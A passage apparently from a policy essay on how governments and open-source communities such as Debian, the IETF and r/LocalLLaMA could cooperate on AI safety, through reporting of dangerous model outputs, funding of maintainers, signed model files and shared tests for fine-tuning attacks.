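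| How fast do rules change? | Usually over years, since states must negotiate and then pass laws | A ban can take a day, but Debian left its constitution unchanged from 2007 to 2015 |
| Which harms does it handle? | Large training runs, dangerous releases by companies, and crimes by people the police can find | Faulty code, malicious files and misleading claims |

The dates for Debian come from the version history in Debian (2016).

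Governments and open-source developers could each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Open-source developers found the xz backdoor, which no government had reported, but only a state could hope to identify and arrest the person behind it. People who modify AI models test new ones within hours of release and may be the first to notice that one gives usable instructions for a weapon. A government could set up an office to receive such reports, as the FBI did informally with amateur biologists. It would have to promise not to prosecute people for the testing behind their reports, or they would not come forward.

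Governments could also pay for maintenance. Germany has funded work on important open-source software since 2022. A second paid maintainer at xz would have made it harder for a stranger to take over, though not impossible, because, as Corbet points out, even maintainers with time and money welcome outside help.

Model files are another area of common interest. If popular tools for running models checked a signature showing who published a file and which model it came from, members would be safer from malicious files. Hosting sites and regulators could also more easily trace modified versions of a dangerous model. Anyone could fork a tool to remove the check, but most people keep the default settings.

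An IETF-style group could write the technical standards for an agreement. Suppose a treaty required companies to test their models against fine-tuning attacks before releasing them. The treaty could refer to the latest version of a public test, and engineers could update the test as attack methods improved, without governments renegotiating the treaty. Experts from countries outside the treaty could take part, and the group would have to answer their objections. The chair would need enough independence to resist companies that wanted an easy test.

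Communities will not help governments with everything. In 2000 the IETF refused to build wiretapping into its standards, although many governments required telephone companies to make wiretaps possible. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA would probably also refuse to report people who remove safeguards. A government is more likely to get help if it starts with problems the members already worry about, such as malicious files and the hijacking of projects like xz.
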